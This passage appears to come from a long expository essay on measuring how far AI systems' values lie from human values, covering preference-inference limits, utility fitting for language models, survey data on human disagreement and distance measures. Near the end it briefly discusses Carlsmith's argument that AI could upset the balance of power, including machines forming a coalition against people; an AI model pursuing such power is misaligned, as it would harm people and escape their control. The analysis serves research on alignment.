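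Suppose Ana can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or take a trip with two steps. Her discount factor is 0.9, and her choices show that the trip is worth 1 more to her than staying at home. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 could explain this with rewards of −909 for the first step and 1,000 for the second, because −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption, but at her real discount factor they make the trip worth −9, which implies that she would rather stay at home.

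The threshold of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour at one discount factor can be almost 1 apart at another, so whichever function the observer picks must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe functions at this distance as nearly orthogonal, which is a slight overstatement, since 0.5 on their scale is an angle of 60°.

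A similar theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead. A third result concerns small errors in the recorded policy. Someone who chooses one option 50.1% of the time is hard to distinguish from someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, even though the two have opposite preferences. Using the wrong constant in a Boltzmann model does not cause this problem, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

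These are worst cases, and they can be contrived. The example needs rewards of around 1,000 to explain a preference of 1. If no reward could be larger than 10, the error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of the trip by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the limits must not exclude the true reward function. Their longer paper also cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors and more accurate ones reduced them.

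### Separating values from irrationality

Observers can't solve this problem by learning a better behavioural model from the same behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always turns that reward function into that behaviour.

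If P always chooses a, P may like a best and choose well, like a least and reliably choose the worst option, or be indifferent and choose a out of habit. Observing P in more environments wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever P does there.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner seek the lowest reward barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish P's utilities from their opposite.

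The explanation from habit is probably simpler than the true one, because it only has to list the behaviour. A realistic account must also specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the habit explanation is simpler with informal arguments, and offer it as a conjecture.

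A reversed sign is the worst possible error when measuring distance. The Pearson distance between P's and Q's utilities is 0.18, but it rises to 0.98 if the sign of Q's utilities is reversed.

Modest assumptions remove much of the difficulty. If we assume that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy, we can rule out that P hates a. Assuming that people would choose differently if they wanted something else rules out that P is acting purely from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful about this approach and point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, which requires shared assumptions. But behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions, and we have less reason to trust them for a machine whose mistakes may be unlike ours.

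### Fitting utilities to a language model

Language models will answer thousands of questions about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The list gives 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the ones likely to be most informative. The researchers asked about each selected pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

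They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the means serve as the utilities.

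Any set of choices produces some fitted numbers, so Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the numbers described something coherent:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model prefer x to y, y to z and z to x? | In under 1% of cases for the largest models |
| Do the utilities predict choices left out of the fitting? | Increasingly well in larger models |
| Is a gamble worth the average utility of its outcomes? | More nearly so in more capable models |
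| Does it value a situation according to where it is likely to lead? | More nearly so in more capable models |
| Does it choose its highest-utility option when answering in its own words? | Over 60% of the time for the largest models |

The first result is impressive, since random answers would produce cycles a quarter of the time. But a system that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would also avoid cycles. Coherence shows that one scale can summarise the answers, but not that it measures anything the model would act on.

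The larger models were also more decisive, which makes strength of preference harder to measure. If a model chooses x over y every time, its answers give only a lower limit on the gap between x and y. The rest of the estimate depends on comparisons with outcomes in between and on the assumed bell curves.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, as measured by cosine similarity, and suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. Their most striking results are exchange rates. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

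U(N) = a ln N + b

They compared these curves and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such estimates are sensitive to errors in utility, because the N that matches a given utility u is an exponential function of u, N = exp((u − b)/a). If a is 0.5, an error of 0.45 in u changes N by a factor of about 2.5.

### Wording, order and context

Averaging over both orders prevents position bias, such as a tendency to answer "A", from favouring either outcome, but the bias can still make preferences look weaker than they are. A model that always answers "A" scores 50% for every pair, the same as a model that is indifferent.

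Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, note that the fits by Mazeika and colleagues stayed coherent when the language, phrasing, capitalization or option labels changed, and when unrelated text was added. They argue that these changes are too superficial. In their own experiments, five models made similar choices whether they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The study collected over 1.2 million decisions.

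In a test with 50 outcomes, the broad ordering of different kinds of outcome stayed the same when the task changed, but rankings within a category often changed. Exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Only about 80% of these choices stayed the same when Trhlik and colleagues swapped the two options. They used only the consistent choices to compare tasks, and still found significant differences in 37% of their tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the least sensitive.

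Some of this variation may not reflect a change in values. A model writing a video script has to speak as the person who will read it out, so its choices may reflect what it expects that person to say. Asking the question with no task attached doesn't give a neutral baseline either, since on the country questions all five models then leaned further towards richer countries than they did on average across tasks. Anyone who publishes a distance computed from a model's utilities should therefore report the context, much as they would report a coverage distribution.

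Using a language model to write down a person's utilities has its own problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies systems that turn a description of what somebody wants into numbers. It tests whether a single stable utility, expressed in dollars, could account for the average judgements, and finds that it could not.

### Choices without motives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the basic finding held. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case.

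They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
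| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although they did respond to the harmful outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

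The dispute is therefore mostly about what the utilities mean. A distance between two sets of utilities measures how much two patterns of answers to forced choices differ. Calling it a distance between values requires evidence that the same preferences guide behaviour elsewhere, and the evidence so far is mixed.

### How the errors reach the distance

Let A and B be two true value functions, and let Â and B̂ be the inferred ones. If d obeys the triangle inequality, then:

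|d(Â, B̂) − d(A, B)| ≤ d(Â, A) + d(B̂, B)

By the triangle inequality, the distance between the inferred value functions Â and B̂ differs from the distance between the true ones, A and B, by at most the sum of the two inference errors. This bound is not guaranteed for measures that violate the triangle inequality, such as KL divergence and normalised regret.

Suppose an observer asks P and Q about every pair of the four outcomes, many times over. Both are Boltzmann-rational, except that they answer one question in ten at random because they aren't paying attention. The observer doesn't know this, takes the logarithm of the odds for each pair and finds the utilities that fit best by least squares. Setting d to 0 gives:

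| Outcome | P, true | P, inferred | Q, true | Q, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 3.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| b | 9 | 2.9 | 9 | 2.9 |
| c | 8 | 2.3 | 10 | 3.6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attentive P would choose c over d 99.97% of the time. The random answers reduce this to 95%, so the observer infers a utility gap of 2.9 instead of 8. The gap between a and b hardly shrinks, because P often chooses b anyway. The inferred utilities therefore understate how much P and Q both hate d, and make their disagreement about the other three look more important.

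Each inferred function has a correlation of 0.987 with the true one, which corresponds to a Pearson distance of 0.08. The measured distance between P and Q is 0.34, and the two errors add up to 0.16, so the true distance must lie between 0.17 and 0.50. The true distance is 0.18, near the bottom of that range, because the same faulty assumption pushed the two estimates away from each other.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. The observer would find that R is 0.87 from P, which is 0.53 further than Q. The error in P's utilities counts twice because it affects both distances, but the total error is still only about 0.25, so R really is further from P than Q is.

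The comparison in the first section's made-up example is less robust to error. Two people were typically 0.3 apart, and a machine was 0.35 from the average person. If every inferred function is off by 0.08, the difference of 0.05 could be wrong by as much as 0.32, so we can't tell which distance is larger. To guarantee the right order, each error would have to be below 0.0125, which requires a correlation with the true function of more than 0.9997. If the machine were 0.9 from the average person, it would be clearly further away than two people typically are from each other, even with errors of 0.08.

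In practice, researchers don't know the true functions, so they can't calculate these errors directly. They can fit a value function to the same person or model twice, with different questions or in different contexts, and measure the distance between the results. If the two fits are 0.2 apart, at least one must be 0.1 or more from the truth. Repeating the fit won't reveal a mistake that both fits share, such as ignoring the random answers.

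Independent errors usually do less damage than the worst case. If each inferred function is the true one plus unrelated noise, the measured correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by each inferred function's correlation with its true function. As with the STARC estimates in Reacher, this makes similar values look further apart. It can also bias a comparison between people and machines, because a machine will answer far more questions, so its values can be inferred more accurately. Suppose the true values of two people and a machine are all 0.3 apart. If the inferred values correlate with the true ones at 0.9 for each person and 1 for the machine, the people will seem to be 0.41 apart, but each will seem only 0.36 from the machine.

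## How far human values lie from one another

If a machine's values are typically 0.35 from people's, we can judge whether that is large by dividing it by the typical distance between people in the sample, the human reference group. A result of 1 means that the machine is as far from people as they are from one another, whichever distance measure we use.

### A ratio and a percentile

The distance ratio compares two medians:

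ratio = (median distance from the candidate to people)/(median distance between people)

We can place a candidate, usually a machine, on the scale of distances between people by giving it a percentile. We find each person's median distance from everyone else, then the candidate's median distance from people. The percentile is the share of people whose median distance is lower than the candidate's.

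Suppose five people's values are points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a candidate is at 6. The median distance between two people is 2.5 and the candidate's median distance from the five people is 4, so the ratio is 1.6. Only the person at 10 has a larger median distance from the others than the candidate does, so the candidate is at the 80th percentile.

The percentile depends only on how the distances rank by size. If we square every distance, the ratio rises to about 2.5 but the percentile stays at 80. This is useful because many distances include a step chosen for mathematical convenience, such as the square root in the Pearson distance. However, the percentile can't show how far outside the human range a candidate is. Candidates at 20 and 100 are both at the 100th percentile, though their ratios are 7.2 and 39.

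Psychologists already rank people in a similar way. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measures how closely each person's beliefs, values and personality match their society's aggregate.

The choice of distance matters in both versions. If P and Q were the only two people and R were a machine, R's ratio would be about 5.3 by the Pearson distance with equal weights, but 1.5 by the Kendall distance.

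### Candidates that score too well

If one person is at −1, another at +1 and a candidate at 0, the people are 2 apart and the candidate is 1 from each, so its ratio is 0.5. By this measure, the candidate is closer to the people than they are to each other, although neither person holds its values. If −1 and +1 are opposite sides of a bitter dispute, 0 may represent either a compromise or indifference to the dispute.

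With a second direction added, suppose the two people are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a candidate is at (0, 1). The candidate is √2, or 1.41, from each person, and the people are 2 apart, so its ratio is 0.71. It still looks closer to each person than they are to each other, even though it differs from both in a direction in which they don't vary at all. The ratio wouldn't reach 1 until the candidate was at (0, 1.73).

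The problem gets worse as the number of directions grows. Suppose people vary independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Squared differences add up, so the average squared distance between two people is 200. For a candidate at the human average in all 100 directions, the average squared distance from people is 100. The candidate could also differ from everyone by 10 in another direction, where people are all alike. That would raise its average squared distance to 200, but its ratio would still be only about 1.

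Mahalanobis distance deals with this by scaling each direction by how much people vary in it:

D(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y))

Here x and y are two lists of values, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much people vary in each value and how the values vary together. If the values are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance among people in that value, adds up the results and takes the square root.

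With only the two people at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the variance in the second direction is zero, so the candidate at (0, 1) is infinitely far away by Mahalanobis distance. A more realistic case has four people at (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The candidate's ratio is still 0.71 with ordinary distance, but it rises to 5.0 with Mahalanobis distance, which stretches the second direction tenfold.

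Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations of attitudes. Suppose two attitudes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, so people who are high on one are nearly always high on the other. A candidate one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second is unremarkable on each attitude separately, but its Mahalanobis distance from the average person is 10.

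### What the correction costs

For the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, the covariance matrix has 125,250 distinct entries. We also need more than 500 people, because otherwise the sample doesn't vary in at least one direction and the formula is undefined.

Even 1,000 people would be too few for a fair comparison. If values follow bell curves, the people used to estimate the matrix have an average squared distance of about 500 from the sample average. A new person from the same population averages about 1,000, because the matrix fits the people in the sample too closely. A machine is never part of the sample, so its values would seem too far from human values unless we compared it with people who were also left out of the estimate.

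A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant to every variance, but the constant then sets the scale of distance in directions where people don't vary. In the example with two people, a constant of 0.01 puts the candidate about 10 from the average person, and a constant of 0.0001 puts it 100 away.

A simpler option is to ignore correlations and divide each squared difference by the variance for that outcome. Business researchers compare national cultures this way, using an index that Kogut and Singh introduced in 1988. This method needs only 500 variances for 500 outcomes, but it would not detect the candidate with the unusual combination of attitudes.

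None of these methods separates important differences from trivial ones. People might all agree about torture because they care deeply about it, but they might also agree about the colour of a paper clip because they don't care. Under these methods, a machine that disagreed with them on either question would count as far from human values.

### What surveys show about disagreement

Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone must die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

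The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. Two people judging the same dilemma of this kind would therefore disagree at most 38% of the time on average. The true figure is probably lower, because other details of a scene can lead nearly everyone to the same choice.

Almost half a million visitors gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics shifted any preference by as much as 0.1 or reversed one. They therefore don't explain the differences between people's preferences, which could still be large.

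Awad and colleagues gave each of 130 countries nine scores, put the scores on a common scale and calculated the straight-line distances between countries. The countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. A country's distance from the United States on these scores correlated at 0.49 with its cultural distance from the United States in a separate survey.

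These are distances between countries. The data are poorly suited to measuring distances between people, because a session has 13 dilemmas and only two of them focus on any one factor, such as age. The dilemmas come from about 26 million possibilities, so two visitors hardly ever see the same one. The visitors also chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries.

The World Values Survey is better for comparing people, because it puts the same questions to nationally representative samples. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. They borrowed the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how separate two populations are:

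F = (H_T − H_g)/H_T

H_T is how often two people drawn from the countries' combined population give different answers, and H_g is how often two people from the same country do. Suppose two-thirds of one country and one-third of another answer yes to a question. Two people then disagree 44% of the time if they come from the same country and 50% of the time if they are drawn from the combined population, so F is 0.11.

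The index F runs from 0 to 1, but an F of 0.6 does not mean twice the distance of 0.3. We can convert F into something closer to the distance ratio, because under the definition above, people from different countries disagree (1 + F)/(1 − F) times as often as people from the same country. Muthukrishna and colleagues also give a formula that makes F twice as large for two countries, so the table shows the result under both formulas. The conversion is exact for one question but approximate when F is averaged over many.

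| Country | Published index, from the United States | Extra disagreement with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 3–5% |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 5–10% |
| Japan | 0.115 | 12–26% |
| China | 0.150 | 16–35% |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 27–61% |

Egypt is the furthest from the United States of all the countries in the survey. Values also differ widely within some countries. The average index between Indian regions is 0.11, more than the 0.093 between India as a whole and the United States. The average between American regions is 0.01.

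These figures probably understate disagreement. People in some countries use the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, so the researchers merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important". As a result, someone who values religion mildly and someone who values it above everything else count as agreeing.

Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, studied answers to questions about norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1–2% of the variance within a country, and the share of variance between countries was about five times as large. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more consensus than disagreement across countries in three separate datasets.

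The share of variance in people's answers that countries account for depends on the subject. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025), it is 31% for sexuality, 26% for religion and 9% for science and technology. It does not exceed 50% for any question.

Members of two groups can be easy to tell apart even if people disagree only slightly more across the groups than within them. Suppose we ask people from two countries 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and on each one two-thirds of the first country and one-third of the second say yes. People from different countries disagree on 56 questions on average and compatriots on 44, a ratio of only 1.25. We could still identify a person's country more than 99.9% of the time by counting their yes answers. Real answers are correlated, which makes this harder, but Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning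 Culture*, trained programs to guess respondents' countries and obtained cultural distances that replicate earlier work. A machine could similarly have a ratio close to 1 and still be easy to recognise as a machine.

### Disagreement or noise?

Developers of language models collect data on disagreement when they ask several people, called annotators, which of two answers is better. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, they might have different values, or they might have the same values and each independently make a mistake, picking the answer they consider worse, 15% of the time. In the second case they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

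Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from their values. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) wrote short descriptions of the values that could explain each person's judgements, then grouped people by them. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did, which would not happen if people disagreed only through carelessness.

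To measure the noise, we can ask each person the same questions twice. If errors are independent and distances are ordinary straight-line ones, then on average:

(true distance)² = (measured distance between people)² − (distance between one person's two sets of answers)²

Suppose two people are typically 0.5 apart and one person's answers shift by 0.3 on a retest. Subtracting the squares (0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16) gives a true distance between people of 0.4. Without this correction, the ratio of a machine's distance from people to the distance between people can come out too low, because noise usually adds more to the second distance than to the first.

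Neither large dataset provides this correction, because the World Values Survey draws new samples for each wave and a Moral Machine visitor is extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice. Noise also inflates the apparent share of variation within countries, because random errors add to the differences between individuals but mostly cancel out in national averages.

The distance between a person's answers on a test and a retest reflects changes of mind and mood as well as carelessness, so it is useful even without correction. A candidate within 0.3 of a person is as close to them as their own answers on another day.

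### Who belongs in the reference group

Sampling a more varied group of people increases the median distance between them, which usually lowers a machine's ratio. If countries account for 10% of the variance, the typical distance between two people from different countries is only about 5% larger than between two people from the same country. For values about sexuality, where the share is 31%, it is about 20% larger. Sampling the whole world instead of one country therefore makes the standard more generous on some subjects than on others.

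Dividing people by nationality or sex can also miss the largest divisions in their values. *Endogenous Partitions* uses survey answers from 81 countries to sort people into groups that minimise antagonism within each group, assuming that antagonism increases with distance. Sorting people into two or three groups reduces antagonism substantially, by about ten times as much as dividing them by predefined traits such as gender. In the United States, religious and moral values largely determine the groups. If a population consists of two distant groups, a candidate halfway between them can get a low ratio while resembling nobody, like the candidate at 0 between −1 and +1.

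A society's norms may also serve as a reference, alongside the values of individuals. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* treats culture as a system of norms that justifies how a society's institutions work and exists outside any one person's mind. A machine's values could fall within the range of individual values and still conflict with norms that its society's courts and schools rely on.

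Another difficulty is that nobody can survey historical people. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, the internet and formal schooling have probably increased differences within countries and reduced those between them, and that surveys a few decades earlier would have produced different results. But between 1981 and 2022, rich Western countries and the rest of the world moved further apart on values such as tolerance and self-expression. In either case, a yardstick based on differences among people alive today would have a different length if we made it again in 50 years, so a machine could be rated more or less alien without having changed.

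Children are human, but a four-year-old can't answer questions about gambles, and we wouldn't normally give one much power. Including children makes sense if we want to know whether a machine's values are within the human range at all, but less sense if we want to know whether it is as suitable for a job as the adults who might otherwise do it.

Extreme personalities affect the measures in different ways. Suppose that on a scale of lack of concern for strangers, 99% of people score 0 and 1% score 1, meaning they have no concern at all. A machine that scores 1 is about ten standard deviations from the average, as is each person in the 1%. If we leave those people out, the variance is zero and the machine is infinitely many standard deviations away. The median distance between people is zero with or without them, so the ratio that divides by it is undefined.

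It would help to also report the distance to the nearest person. In this example that distance is zero if the 1% are included, which shows that a few people do hold the machine's values. We still might not want such a machine, just as we might not want those people in charge.

Finally, people's quick answers may differ from what they would say after thinking. Moral Machine visitors decide with a click whether imaginary pedestrians live or die, and Awad and colleagues expect that preferences could change once real cars kill identifiable people. If reflection brings people closer together, quick answers overstate the distance between people, and machines judged against that distance look too human. If reflection drives people apart, quick answers understate the distance.

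### Would people be alien to one another?

A ratio of 1 is reassuring only if people would be safe in the hands of a random stranger. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether anyone who thinks that value is fragile can believe this. If extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values would ruin the future, that seems to be true of other people's values as well as a machine's. People certainly resemble one another more than they resemble an AI, but we can't tell from the argument how much resemblance is enough to be safe.

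Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that people's values are similar enough for one person's ideal future to be good by another's standards. Yudkowsky counts as worthless a future in which people have wonderful experiences in a simulation, out of contact with reality, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common and often agree about everyday cases. But given unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

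Carlsmith also discusses an argument by Nate Soares, who expects early AIs to have tangled minds whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their inconsistencies. He observes that this is also a fair description of people.

Selfishness is a more ordinary source of disagreement. Suppose Bob and Sally each want a cake for themselves and don't care what happens to it otherwise, while a machine wants it destroyed. There are three possible outcomes: Bob gets the cake, Sally gets it, or it is destroyed. The utilities of these outcomes are (1, 0, 0) for Bob, (0, 1, 0) for Sally and (0, 0, 1) for the machine. Every pair has a Pearson distance of 0.87, so the machine's ratio is exactly 1.

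We could instead describe the outcomes as "I get the cake", "another person gets it" and "nobody gets it". Bob and Sally then have identical values and, measured by the ratio, the machine is infinitely far from them. This second description better shows how Bob and Sally are alike, but the first better predicts whether they will fight over the cake.

One reply to Carlsmith's argument is that people's values would converge if they reflected long enough. He calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that selfish desires are easily satisfied, after which people would use their remaining resources more generously. Carlsmith asks why we couldn't give machines desires that are just as easily satisfied, if that solves the problem for people.

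He doesn't accept the bleak conclusion. He thinks a great many people, even with unlimited power, would create a far better future than a paperclip maker would. If he is right, differences on the human scale don't destroy all value, and we have some evidence about how much values can differ and still lead to a good future. If no difference were tolerable, the person whose answers shift by 0.3 on a retest couldn't be trusted with their own future.

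Carlsmith suggests that the problem may be more about power than values. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength prevent anyone from imposing theirs on everyone. This offers little reassurance if AI upsets the balance of power. He also questions how much better many competing machines would be than a single dominant one if none of them cared about people.

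One objection, made in a reply to the essay, is that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad for the same reason. Yet most of us are probably no worse off for sharing the world with eight billion people instead of 800 million. The comparison works best for machines that have to trade and obey laws as people do. The reply makes an exception for warlike machines and for machines that form a coalition against people.

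## Language models measured against people

We can compare a language model's distance from people with the distances between people only if both answer the same questions in the same form. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) nearly met this condition in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, where they had 35 people and 12 language models rank the same 140 moral statements using a Q-sort, a method psychologists use to study how a person's priorities fit together.

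Each person placed the 140 statements in nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. The two end columns held eight statements each and the middle one held 28, so nobody could rate every statement extremely important. Half of the people took more than 44 minutes. The models ranked the statements from top to bottom, and a program filled the columns in that order. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0, where its output should vary least, and ten times at 0.7.

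Zheng and colleagues found three groups whose members sorted the statements similarly, and named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. They then worked out a typical sort for each group. Each statement's scores in the three typical sorts are its coordinates, so the 140 statements become points in a three-dimensional space.

They built a similar space for each model from its ten runs and compared it with the human one using two scores. For Procrustes similarity, they rotated the human points to fit the model's as closely as possible, then correlated the coordinates. For the other score, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the distances separating all 9,730 pairs of statements in the two spaces. A perfect match scores 1 on both. Unrelated sets of points score about 0 on the rank correlation but roughly 0.1 on Procrustes similarity, because rotating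 the points to fit increases any chance resemblance.

These are some of the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Correlation between its own runs | Procrustes similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
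| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

No model scored above 0.372 on Procrustes similarity or 0.176 on rank correlation. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the two smaller Qwen3 models have no score at this temperature because their rankings hardly changed between runs.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

A perfectly consistent model can't get a score because its coordinates come from the variation between its own runs. The calculation finds the three main patterns in which the runs differ, and a statement's coordinates show how strongly it moves with each pattern. A statement that the model puts in the same column every time therefore has coordinates of zero, whether that column is the top or the bottom. In the human space, by contrast, a statement at the top of all three typical sorts is at (4, 4, 4) and one at the bottom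 of all three is at (−4, −4, −4).

A model that reproduced the Empathic Protection sort perfectly in all ten runs would match the priorities of the largest human group exactly, but it would get no score. If it made a few random mistakes in each run, its score would depend on those mistakes.

The published figures suggest that this is a real problem. Among the nine models with a score at temperature 0, the correlation between self-consistency and Procrustes similarity is −0.82, and it is about the same at temperature 0.7. Less consistent models tended to score as more similar to people.

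Zheng and colleagues also report a more direct comparison, which they use as a fallback. They average a model's runs, correlate the result with each of the three typical human sorts, and keep the highest correlation. Across all models and temperatures, the median is 0.143 and the maximum is 0.332. These correspond to Pearson distances of about 0.65 and 0.58, compared with 0.71 for unrelated rankings. Models that scored higher on this comparison tended to score lower on Procrustes similarity (a correlation of −0.409), so which models count as close to human values depends heavily on the measure.

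The direct comparison looks bad for the models, but we don't know how a person would do on it. The study calculates how strongly each person's sort is associated with each group, but those people helped define the groups, which raises their figures. A fair test would leave out one person at a time, work out the typical sorts from the other 34, and score that person the same way as the models.

A model's ranking also depends on how the researchers word the prompt. When they reworded it for GPT-5.1, the model's new average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. Each average came from just three runs, and GPT-5.1's rankings vary between runs even with the same prompt. But if the wording had no effect, two such averages should still correlate at about 0.73, so most of the change seems to come from the wording.

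Some of the human results are also odd. In the typical sort for Empathic Protection, the bottom column, which the instructions reserve for the most harmful or troubling principles, includes the statements that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally and that protecting civil liberties is a core moral task. Most people would accept nearly all 140 statements, and eight have to go at the bottom, but it is surprising that these two did while several statements praising wealth and status did not. People may have been tired by that stage of the sorting. Removing any one person hardly changes the three groups, but that check wouldn't reveal a problem that affected most of the sorts.

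The sample is also narrow in some ways. The 35 people live in 22 countries, but 31 of them are under 35, and the researchers recruited them through personal networks.

### Comparisons with whole populations

Earlier researchers used opinion surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with those of American poll respondents, and Durmus and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon distance to compare models' answers with those of respondents from many countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues asked which populations a model's answers resemble.

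Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where moving all the answers by one step on the scale counts as 1. Suppose everyone in a country says that family is "very important", while one model's answer is always "rather important", one step away, and another's is always "not at all important", three steps away. The models' Wasserstein distances from the country are 1 and 3. Their Jensen–Shannon distances are the same, because that measure ignores the order of the answers and neither model ever gives the same answer as the people.

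Neither distance shows whether a model's answers are within the range of individual people's. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and each person always gives the same answer. The Wasserstein distance from the population is 0.4 for a person who says yes and 0.6 for one who says no, an average of 0.48 across people. A model that says yes 60% of the time is at distance 0, closer than any person. A model that always says yes is at 0.4, although it answers exactly as most people do.

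More recent studies often ask models to imitate respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds that models reproduce a group's answers well when asked for the whole distribution at once. The mismatch with the real distribution is then 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when a model gives one answer at a time. Predicting a particular person's answer is much harder. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also gets a fairly accurate spread of answers to political questions by asking for a distribution, but the models overstate disagreement where people nearly all agree.

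This is evidence that the models encode what people think. A model can encode how many Americans support a policy without supporting it, just as a pollster can know the number without sharing the view.

Simulated people would also make a poor human reference group. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that simulated answers are less spread out than real ones and use fewer of the available options. For 28 of the outcomes in one dataset, every simulated person gave the same answer. If simulated people had half the spread of real ones, they would be half as far from one another, and the distance ratio for a machine far from all of them would be about twice what it should be.

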